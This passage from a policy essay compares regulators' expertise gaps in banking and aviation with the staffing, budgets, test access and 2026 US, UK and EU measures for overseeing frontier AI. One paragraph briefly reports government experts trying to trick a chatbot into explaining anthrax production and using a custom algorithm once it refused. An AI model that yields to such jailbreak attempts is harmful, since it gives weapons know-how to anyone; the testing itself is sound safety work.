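Icelandic officials were poorly informed too. A governor of Iceland's central bank told the commission that the bank learned only after mid-2008 that Icesave money was going to Iceland. He called it a bad mistake to have stopped collecting separate deposit figures for each branch. *Lessons from a collapse of a financial system* points out that the single market rested on the assumption that home regulators were exercising adequate control. The host country was relying on Iceland, with about 300,000 people, to supervise banks that had grown far larger than the Icelandic economy.

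Britain had emergency powers by the time Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008. According to a report highly critical of Britain, published by the Government of Iceland, the FSA blocked transfers out of the country on 3 October, and the British government froze Landsbanki's assets five days later under an anti-terrorism law. Such powers can keep a bank's remaining money in the country but cannot recover what it has already lent elsewhere.

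The Dutch central bank had even less room to act. DutchNews.nl's *‘Central bank could not warn on Icesave’* (2009) reports that 128,000 Dutch savers had about €2 billion in Icesave accounts, and that taxpayers bore much of the cost of compensating them. An inquiry for the finance ministry found that the central bank had very limited options because the FME was responsible for supervision, and that the central bank could not issue a warning. From August 2008 the central bank tried and failed to persuade Landsbanki and the FME to act. Dutch officials saw that something was wrong, so more expertise would not have solved their main problem.

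British MPs concluded that host countries' regulators need authority over the foreign banks operating there. Bridging & Commercial's *FSA branded 'impotent' by MPs* quotes their complaint about the FSA's "lack of any jurisdiction" over another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, when the FSA received warnings in 2005. According to *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee later recommended that global banks operate in each country through standalone subsidiaries supervised by that country's regulator.

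Kaupthing offers a partial test of that idea because it held its British internet accounts in a subsidiary, so they did not depend on Iceland's deposit guarantee fund. This helped to protect savers, but the British authorities still had to close the subsidiary in October 2008. Using subsidiaries also means that a group needs more money in each country, because it cannot move money freely across borders.

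### What a few specialists can do, and the price of doing more

Canada's test flights and its five-step rule took few people. Small authorities can also pool their staff. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, including those of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They spent two intensive weeks with Boeing's certification records. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), identified gaps in how the FAA assessed changes to existing designs. However, the FAA set their remit and said their work would not inform its decision on returning the aircraft to service.

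A small authority cannot repeat the whole certification of an aircraft. Witnesses told the Canadian House of Commons committee that certifying the Airbus 220 took about 160,000 person-hours. At 1,700 working hours a year, a team of 20, the size of Brazil's, would need nearly five years. Manufacturers also warned that abandoning mutual recognition would badly damage Canada's aerospace industry, which relies on other countries accepting Canadian certificates. The head of the Air Canada pilots' union nevertheless wanted Canada to certify aircraft independently, because relying on the FAA could mean relying on checks it had delegated to Boeing.

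The benefit of a second review depends on how independent it is. Suppose each review misses one dangerous flaw in five. Two fully independent reviews would both miss only one in 25. But if the second team checks only the areas the first team identifies, it will miss nearly everything the first team missed, and the two reviews together will still miss close to one in five. The same reasoning would apply to a country that accepts another country's tests of an AI model.

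Shared rules also make reviews less independent. Because the rules treated the MAX as a change to an existing design, Boeing could keep an old crew-alerting design on it without meeting the latest standard, and another authority applying the same rules would have little reason to object.

Turnbull preferred to keep validation "scalable", with deeper reviews in selected areas. This takes much less work than certifying every aircraft again, but the validating authority has to choose the areas itself. In November 2018, three weeks after the first crash, Canada and the FAA had signed a plan to move toward accepting each other's approvals with little or no technical review. Turnbull told MPs that the plan did not apply to large airliners and that its goal concerned him, because Canada would "lose the ability to calibrate" its reviews to how well the other authority was doing its job.

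## What happened when regulators tried to close the gap

Foreign authorities could recheck only part of the FAA's work, so domestic regulators had to make most of the reforms themselves. Bank supervisors began their reforms after the 2008 crisis, and the FAA began its own after the second 737 MAX crash. They often changed several things at once, so it is hard to attribute a result to any one reform. It is easier to tell which reforms were still in force in 2026, and several had already weakened by then.

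### Making banks challenge their own models

Banks can pay for modelling skill that supervisors can't afford, so one remedy is to make banks use that skill to check their own models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance asked banks for "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people look for a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve's letter introducing the guidance, this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

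Competence and influence are the equivalents, inside the bank, of skill and authority. A validator, who tests other people's models, needs the mathematics to find a mistake and enough standing to make a profitable trading desk accept a higher risk figure. Incentives matter because a validator whose bonus depends on that desk may not look very hard. Supervision also becomes easier, because an examiner doesn't have to rebuild the model and can instead ask who challenged it, what they found and what the bank changed. If validators reviewed 40 models in a year and altered none, the examiner has reason to be suspicious, even without following the mathematics.

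The model risk guidance works only if examiners question banks about their models. It was about ten months old when JPMorgan adopted its misleading value-at-risk model, which the OCC did not challenge. It was still in force when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) changed its models' assumptions instead of its business. These failures don't prove that the guidance was useless, since outsiders seldom hear about bad models that a bank's own validators stopped.

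The agencies replaced the guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, independence and organisational standing. It also recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, the check that would have exposed the German banks' default estimates. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on examining models.

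The legal change is smaller than it sounds. Supervisory guidance was not legally binding before either, and examiners may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In October 2025, however, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit the definition of unsafe practices mostly to those likely to cause material financial harm, and Tarullo reports that the Federal Reserve has aligned its supervision with this standard. He points out that a flawed risk model will probably do no visible harm until a later shock, so an examiner who finds a weak validation team in a calm year would struggle to show that material harm was likely. Supervisors have lost much of their means of insisting on effective challenge, though the idea itself has survived.

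The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly changing. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems, although the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, examiners have the least guidance on the models they are probably least able to judge, though it is reasonable to hesitate before writing guidance for a technology that may soon look different.

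### Running the regulator's own models

The Federal Reserve built its own models for the bank stress tests it began in 2009. It invents a severe recession, specifying unemployment, house prices and share prices, and collects detailed data on each large bank's loans and trading positions. Its staff then estimate how much each bank would lose. Since 2020, the results have directly determined part of each bank's capital requirement. A bank whose capital ratio would fall from 12 percent to 8 percent in the imagined recession must hold a buffer of at least 4 percentage points above the minimum.

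A bank can't reduce this buffer by lowering its own default estimates, because the Federal Reserve applies its own models to every bank. The Fed's staff also see many banks' loans together, which the German supervisors did not. This is the clearest case in either industry of a regulator developing its own expertise instead of relying on the specialists.

The drawback is that the regulator's mistakes affect every bank at once, and a test covers only the dangers in its scenario. The 2022 scenario assumed that interest rates would fall, so a bank full of long-term bonds would have looked safe. That same year, rising rates wiped out the market value of SVB's equity. SVB wasn't in the test anyway, because it had grown too recently. A good model isn't enough either, since nobody followed up on the model that showed SVB's liquidity problem.

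Banks complained that they could not examine the stress test models that determined their capital requirements, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments. Outsiders could then find errors, which would be an improvement. The tests have lasted longer than most of the post-crisis changes to supervision, but publication would make them easier to game, because banks would learn which assets the models treat leniently and could buy more of them.

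### Inspecting models bank by bank

When the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it inherited hundreds of models that national authorities had approved, and it decided to re-examine the most important ones. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which began in 2016 and followed a common method. The teams examined models of loan defaults, trading losses and losses from the default of a trading partner.

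Investigators recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30 percent as severe, meaning that they affected, or could affect, a bank's finances, capital or control of its risks. Most investigations found severe deficiencies.

| What the teams examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Probability of default, loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Loss given default, the same loans | 95% |
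| Either estimate, loans to larger companies and to banks | 96% |
| Value-at-risk method | About 60% |
| Validation and governance, models of trading partners' defaults | 60% |

Larger companies seldom default, so banks had few cases from which to estimate default rates and the resulting losses. Some banks had not based their loss estimates on actual losses or representative data.

When a model understated the capital a bank needed, the ECB immediately restricted the model's use or required a more cautious calculation. It estimated that its restrictions and the model changes it approved would together raise the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. At a requirement of 8 percent, that is roughly €22 billion of additional capital. These changes alone lowered the average bank's main capital ratio by 0.71 percentage points.

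The number of findings is a poor guide to their importance. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national authorities interpreted the rules differently or because the rules were unclear. Risk.net reported in *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models* that fixing the trading models added only €11 billion to risk-weighted assets, about 4 percent of the total increase.

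The ECB's demands also varied with the kind of rule. It was more likely to tell a bank to change its method where the rules were precise, as in calculating a default rate, while it often asked banks to document, analyse and justify their choices where they were free to design their own approach. Asking for reasons is fair, since there may be several sound ways to build a model. But this pattern is also what one would expect if even a well-staffed inspection team finds it hard to prove a bank's judgement wrong.

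The 12 percent increase is far below the 76 percent shortfall that Behn and colleagues calculated for German loans, but the figures are not directly comparable. Behn and colleagues measured loans against defaults around a recession. Several years later, the ECB mainly checked whether models met the rules, which a model can do and still be too optimistic.

Even so, this is the best-documented gain from any of the banking reforms. The ECB was assessing its own project, but the extra capital is measurable, and each restriction stays in place until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has fixed the problem. The review is also evidence that skilled people with enough time and the power to act can find and correct errors that got through earlier approvals. It took about five years and was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had undertaken, so they are unlikely to repeat it often.

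### Relying less on models

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argued that regulators should not try to match the banks' complexity. Haldane was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought that simple rules might work better in banking too, because nobody has enough data for complicated ones. A large bank's models could contain millions of estimated parameters, while a typical credit-risk model drew on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis. A model fitted to so short a history can reflect chance events rather than lasting patterns.

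One study covered about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. The risk-weighted capital ratios that banks reported beforehand did not distinguish the failures from the survivors. The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets with no risk weights, did distinguish them and was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed.

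The result reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks have simpler risks, which are easier to weight correctly. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them toward riskier assets.

To find out which was more likely, they predicted failures among the American banks, first with five standard indicators of a bank's health and then with one. When they estimated the five-indicator model on only 100 banks, it did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. This supports their general case for simplicity but doesn't rule out that banks had adapted to the leverage rule.

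That possibility is the main objection to simple rules. Under a 3 percent leverage requirement, a bank needs $3 million of capital for $100 million of government bonds and the same amount for $100 million of business loans. A bank that wants higher returns will prefer the loans. Banks had gamed the simple risk weights of the first Basel rules in a similar way, which was one reason regulators let them use models. A ratio that predicts failure well when banks aren't trying to meet it may therefore predict less well once it becomes a requirement.

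Combining the rules makes them harder to game, because risk weights penalise banks that hold many risky loans and a leverage requirement limits banks that understate their risks. The Bank of England's (2012) summary of the speech lists five lessons. One is to put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with risk-weighted ratios, and another is to have more experienced supervisors working from a smaller rulebook. Simple rules still require skill, since someone has to notice when a bank has found a way around them.

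In 2017 the Basel Committee adopted a compromise called the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must count total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by skewing its estimates even lower. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025.

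The floor restrains a bank much less when its modelled risk weights start well above it. In the earlier example of a €1 billion loan portfolio, halving the estimated probability of default cut the risk weight from 92.3 to 69.6 percent. If those were the bank's only loans and their standard weight was 100 percent, the floor would stop the fall at 72.5 percent, and the bank would still get almost nine-tenths of the reduction. The floor limits the damage from a bad model but does not help anyone identify one.

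The committee went further with operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Banks had been using their own models to estimate these losses in the worst year in a thousand, though no bank has nearly enough history to do so. The 2017 agreement replaced these models with a standard formula. It also barred banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for some types of borrower that rarely default. The ECB's inspectors found loss models for such borrowers that needed restrictions. Removing a model is the surest way to close the expertise gap around it, but the supervisor also loses any accurate information about risk that the model provided.

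### Taking certificates back from Boeing

The FAA could not simplify an aircraft, so its reforms focused on who checks it. Boeing does its delegated work through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a type of arrangement that the FAA introduced in 2009. The company runs a unit of its own employees who make certification findings for the agency. The FAA used to call these employees authorized representatives and now calls them unit members.

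In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also required the agency to approve each manufacturer employee who would act on its behalf, and to stop companies from interfering with those employees' work. The law therefore addressed missing information and weak authority as well as skill.

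The protection against interference was slow to take effect. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, its internal auditor, reviewed the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories between 2022 and 2024. Its report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), found that the FAA issued its instructions on interference in September 2022, almost two years after the law. Boeing then took nine months to add the required details to its manual. The auditors also reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's ODA staff. The FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Employees may well decide not to complain if they must wait a year for the outcome while still working for the company.

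The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, using only its own staff for the 737 MAX since November 2019 and for the 787 since February 2022. When Boeing's employees did the final inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time, even if its delivery schedule left them too little time to inspect it properly. The FAA relieved this pressure by making Boeing book inspections in advance.

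On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Investigators found that Boeing workers had opened the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and a photograph taken after they closed it showed no retaining bolts in three visible places.

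The FAA had already been certifying every new 737 MAX itself for four years when one lost its door plug, so that aircraft had passed an FAA inspection. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) nevertheless describes Boeing's loss of the power to certify its jets as a response to the accident. Bolts behind a cabin wall are hard to check on a finished aircraft, whoever employs the inspector. A regulator that takes back a task removes a conflict of interest but may be no better at spotting the defect.

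The audit explains why more inspections had not helped much. The FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times in three years, though its policy required only 54 audits. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors largely chose which ones to examine. They seldom visited outside the first weekday shift, and unless they found a problem, the FAA's database did not record which processes they had checked.

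Inspectors also treated most problems as isolated. They found 107 inspection and testing problems at the 737 factory and classed three as systemic. One of the supposedly isolated problems was a flaw in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. On at least three occasions, the FAA accepted this explanation for repeated failures at a supplier: "[p]rogram mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset".

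A simpler check might have caught more. Before making a part in quantity, a manufacturer should inspect an early example in full to confirm that the factory can produce it as designed. Only one of the 787's seven main fuselage sections had passed such an inspection, and it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not do its first inspection until the 534th section it made. The FAA manager overseeing 787 production did not know that the inspections were missing, but could have found out without any engineering skill by asking for the paperwork.

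Congress had requested the audit in 2021, so the auditors were already at work when the door plug blew out. Their findings are therefore less vulnerable to hindsight than those of an inquiry prompted by a disaster. They made 16 recommendations, including better targeting of inspections, a proper review of suppliers and faster handling of complaints about pressure. The FAA accepted all 16, but this was only a commitment to act.

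### What the alternating weeks can show

One recommendation was to set measurable conditions for returning the certificate powers to Boeing. FAA officials had begun the process of returning them in August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident. The official who drafted the request to return them thought quality was steadily improving. But when the auditors analysed that official's own data on the 737, they found that the average number of problems per inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month, or almost three over the whole period. For the 787, the FAA had made only three inspections. The managers who supported the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of undue pressure. The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for the decision, but it could not produce them.

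From September 2025, the FAA used a better method, alternating weeks with Boeing in carrying out the final safety checks (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*). The same factories were building the same aircraft, so quality should have been similar from week to week. If pressure from managers was making Boeing's inspectors overlook half of the problems they should have reported, their weeks would have produced about half as many findings as the FAA's. After eight months of similar results, the FAA returned Boeing's certification powers in full in July 2026.

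This is fairly good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were not much more lenient than the FAA's during the comparison. However, they knew the agency was comparing them, and Boeing had good reason not to pressure them until it got its powers back. The FAA has promised to continue its audits and inspections, but it will find it harder to notice if standards fall without regular weeks in which its own inspectors do the work.

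The comparison also can't detect problems that both sides miss, such as bolts hidden behind a wall panel, and it may not show whether inspectors can find rare defects. If each side certified 200 aircraft and one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous hidden fault, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of Boeing's 200 had the fault. The results would then look the same even if Boeing's inspectors could never have found it.

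The alternating weeks covered finished aircraft rather than designs, and a 737 MAX with the original version of MCAS would have matched its approved design. Design work offers no similar comparison, because the FAA and Boeing do not separately certify the same design.

### Hiring supervisors and then cutting them

Whether regulators have become better staffed depends on what their numbers are compared with. Haldane and Madouros calculated that Britain had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011, but noted that none of the additional staff had foreseen the crisis. Tarullo compares staff with the size of the banks and finds that US agencies fell behind. The OCC had only about 27 percent more examiners in 2024 than in 1999.

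Neither count is a good measure of skill. A senior FAA official told the auditors that new inspectors often have narrow experience and choose to audit the processes they already know. In banking, Tarullo argues that time spent examining a small bank's loans no longer prepares a junior supervisor for a large bank's derivatives. He quotes Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, who called supervision a craft that requires "a nose for b.s." as well as fluency with numbers. People acquire this skill over years on the job, so an agency that lets experienced staff go can't quickly replace them.

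US bank regulators have nevertheless begun to cut staff. Tarullo cites reports from 2025 that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30 percent and that the OCC was also losing jobs. When the Texas thrifts lost nearly all their supervisors in 1983, they took more risks. A 30 percent cut is much less drastic, and an agency that removed its weakest staff and least useful tasks might lose little. But agencies that cut staff often lose their stronger people, because those with the best outside offers find it easiest to leave.

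The Federal Reserve has also restricted what the remaining supervisors can do. Since April 2026 they have needed specific approval for "horizontal" reviews, which compare the same practice at several banks. Tarullo accepts that some limits were justified because supervisors sometimes used these reviews to impose particular procedures on banks. But comparing banks is one of the few ways to catch a low default estimate that looks reasonable on its own. Under a change made in November 2025, a large bank can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient.

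Tarullo thinks supervision is easier to loosen than rules. An agency must publish a proposal and invite comments to change a capital rule, but its leaders can relax supervision by giving staff new instructions. He calls this "stealth deregulation". Few people object in good times, because most households and businesses want credit and are not thinking about the next crisis. He cites a study of confidential records in which examiners became stricter after periods of stress and more permissive as the economy grew.

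The reforms mostly fit this view. Regulators took years to agree on the output floor and the ban on operational-risk models, but an examiner's superiors cannot waive them. The effective-challenge guidance, the larger supervisory staffs and the comparisons between banks depended more on the agencies' leaders, and all three were weakened within about a year. The FAA ended its certificate checks by a similar internal decision, though only after gathering evidence for it.

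Relying on rules has its own weakness, because regulators may never adopt them. Requiring more banks to count declines in the value of their bonds would have revealed SVB's problem to even an unskilled examiner. The US agencies proposed this in July 2023 in a larger package that they later abandoned. In March 2026, three years after SVB failed, they proposed it again in a package that was considerably more favourable to banks.

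## Staff, pay and access at today's AI oversight bodies

The public bodies that oversee frontier AI are about three years old, so they have had little time to build the kind of experienced staff that US bank regulators are now cutting. Governments set up the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration renamed the US body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

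The British institute researches and tests AI models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. CAISSI does similar work with far less money. The EU AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission, enforces a law and can fine developers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No public count | More than 125 in 2025, not all technical |
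| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million to $15 million, depending on the source | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Top pay for specialists | About £145,000 ($190,000) in 2025 | About $195,000 in 2025 | EU civil service scales |
| Computing power | Priority use of national supercomputers; amount unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it |
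| Access to internal records | What developers agree to share | What developers agree to share | Can demand documents and information |
| Power to stop a release | None | None of its own | Can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

### Staff and pay

The AI Security Institute has recruited many of its senior staff from the industry it examines. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

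These people test models directly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The panel that reviewed Northern Rock, by contrast, worked from its colleagues' conclusions. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* calls the institute the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. The advertisement is meant to attract applicants, but the comparison with the United States supports its claim.

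CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST (2026), the standards institute to which CAISSI belongs, gives $11 million, and IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. The figures may cover different years or different funds. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

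NIST planned to raise the centre's budget to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, about a third of the British figure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The House science committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The increase had evidently not taken effect by November, when ABC News still gave the budget as $10 million.

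Government specialists earn much less than they could at a frontier AI developer. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the ceiling on ordinary US federal salaries was about $195,000. That December, OpenAI advertised $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparations for severe risks. Because that job is senior, the comparison overstates the typical gap in salary, but it also leaves out the shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

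The British institute has still hired highly skilled people, which Bond and Glode's model would not predict, perhaps because it offers influence over government that developers can't. It advertises "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and a researcher who already has an offer from OpenAI may value that influence much more than a junior analyst does.

CAISI has had more trouble keeping people. ABC News reports that it hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Losing them would be serious for a team that may have only a few dozen people,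 even if they kept working on AI.

### Who tests the models

Developers do most of the safety testing themselves. They decide which dangers to test for and usually publish a summary when they release a model.

AI developers let outside evaluators test their models, largely on the developers' terms. In 2025, for example, the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training, which is more than most outsiders get. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication.

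Government testers depend on similar agreements. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release because both companies had agreed to it. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) describes "voluntary agreements" with developers and unclassified tests that focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. CAISSI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and its website features an assessment of one, the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A government can therefore find it easier to examine a foreign rival's open model than the most capable model made in its own country.

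These arrangements resemble delegation in aviation because the firm's own employees do most of the checking and the government relies on their results. The legal difference is that the FAA delegates part of its own legal duty to Boeing's employees. No agency has delegated such a duty to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither US nor British law requires the government to find that a model is safe. The government therefore has no delegated power to withdraw if a developer tests carelessly.

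The US government has instead asked developers to hire their own auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls". ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

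*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists six companies that signed the voluntary pledges, including SpaceX in place of xAI, which it had absorbed. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. The pledges set no deadline for finishing an audit.

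An auditor that the company selects and pays has a conflict of interest similar to that of a Boeing employee who certifies Boeing's work. The terms Stan describes do not include the safeguards Congress added for Boeing's employees in 2020. However, a large audit firm has other clients, so it depends less on any one company than an employee does.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both it and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also required large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

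The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them. This would reverse the arrangement at Boeing and give the government much better information, but the evaluators would sit among the people they were checking, as the New York Fed's examiners did. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three, and note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

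### What the US government did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

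Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less. Even the full period allows little time for manual work. If 100 specialists each spent 21 eight-hour days on one model, they would put in about 17,000 hours, roughly a tenth of the time it took to certify the Airbus 220, according to testimony heard by Canadian MPs. The comparison exaggerates the difference because software can run many AI tests without supervision, but people still have to design the tests and interpret the results.

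The order also gives the civilian testers a small role. It lists NIST's director among the people the agencies should consult when designing the framework, but not among the officials the NSA director should consult about individual models. The classified test covers only hacking, while CAISI also looks at biological and chemical weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time, and an assessor that works mainly for the Defense Department is less independent of the government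 than of developers.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, applying export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5 and called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using it. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even when the foreigner is in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models and restored them on July 1.

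Later in June, OpenAI also changed its plans and limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The foundation describes the result as involuntary pre-approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, although the two think tanks have very different politics.

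Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that the government used the voluntary system to influence the release of two of the most powerful models. The timing suggests that in June the government was instead relying on export law and informal pressure, since the agencies had until August to design the framework. It could therefore still force a model off the market even if every developer refused to take part.

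It is hard to judge whether the government used this power well. Anthropic and OpenAI called its actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which had argued with the administration over military use of its models. Officials may also have had sound technical reasons that they could not safely publish. Secrecy protects details that would help attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from telling whether an order was well founded or vindictive.

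The framework is also secret. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 and had no plans to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release it in a coalition letter in September, and the administration was still refusing in early November. Aviation rules are published, so aircraft makers and their critics can at least argue about the same rules, as they did over the speed of birds in engine tests.

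After the June orders, the administration considered a more predictable system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, which gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator. The new AI body would also report to the SEC. Claims Journal adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week. In his version, industry would pay for the experts and computing power, and a board of independent specialists would review models.

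Industry money could let such a body pay staff far more than CAISI can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that industry and the administration might soon agree on the idea. But a draft order that had circulated within the administration had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess (2026), *US still pinning down AI approach*. The voluntary audits came a month later.

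California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office has the broadest formal powers of the three bodies. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Makers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

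Every such developer must keep technical documents about its model and hand them over on request. Developers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. They must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

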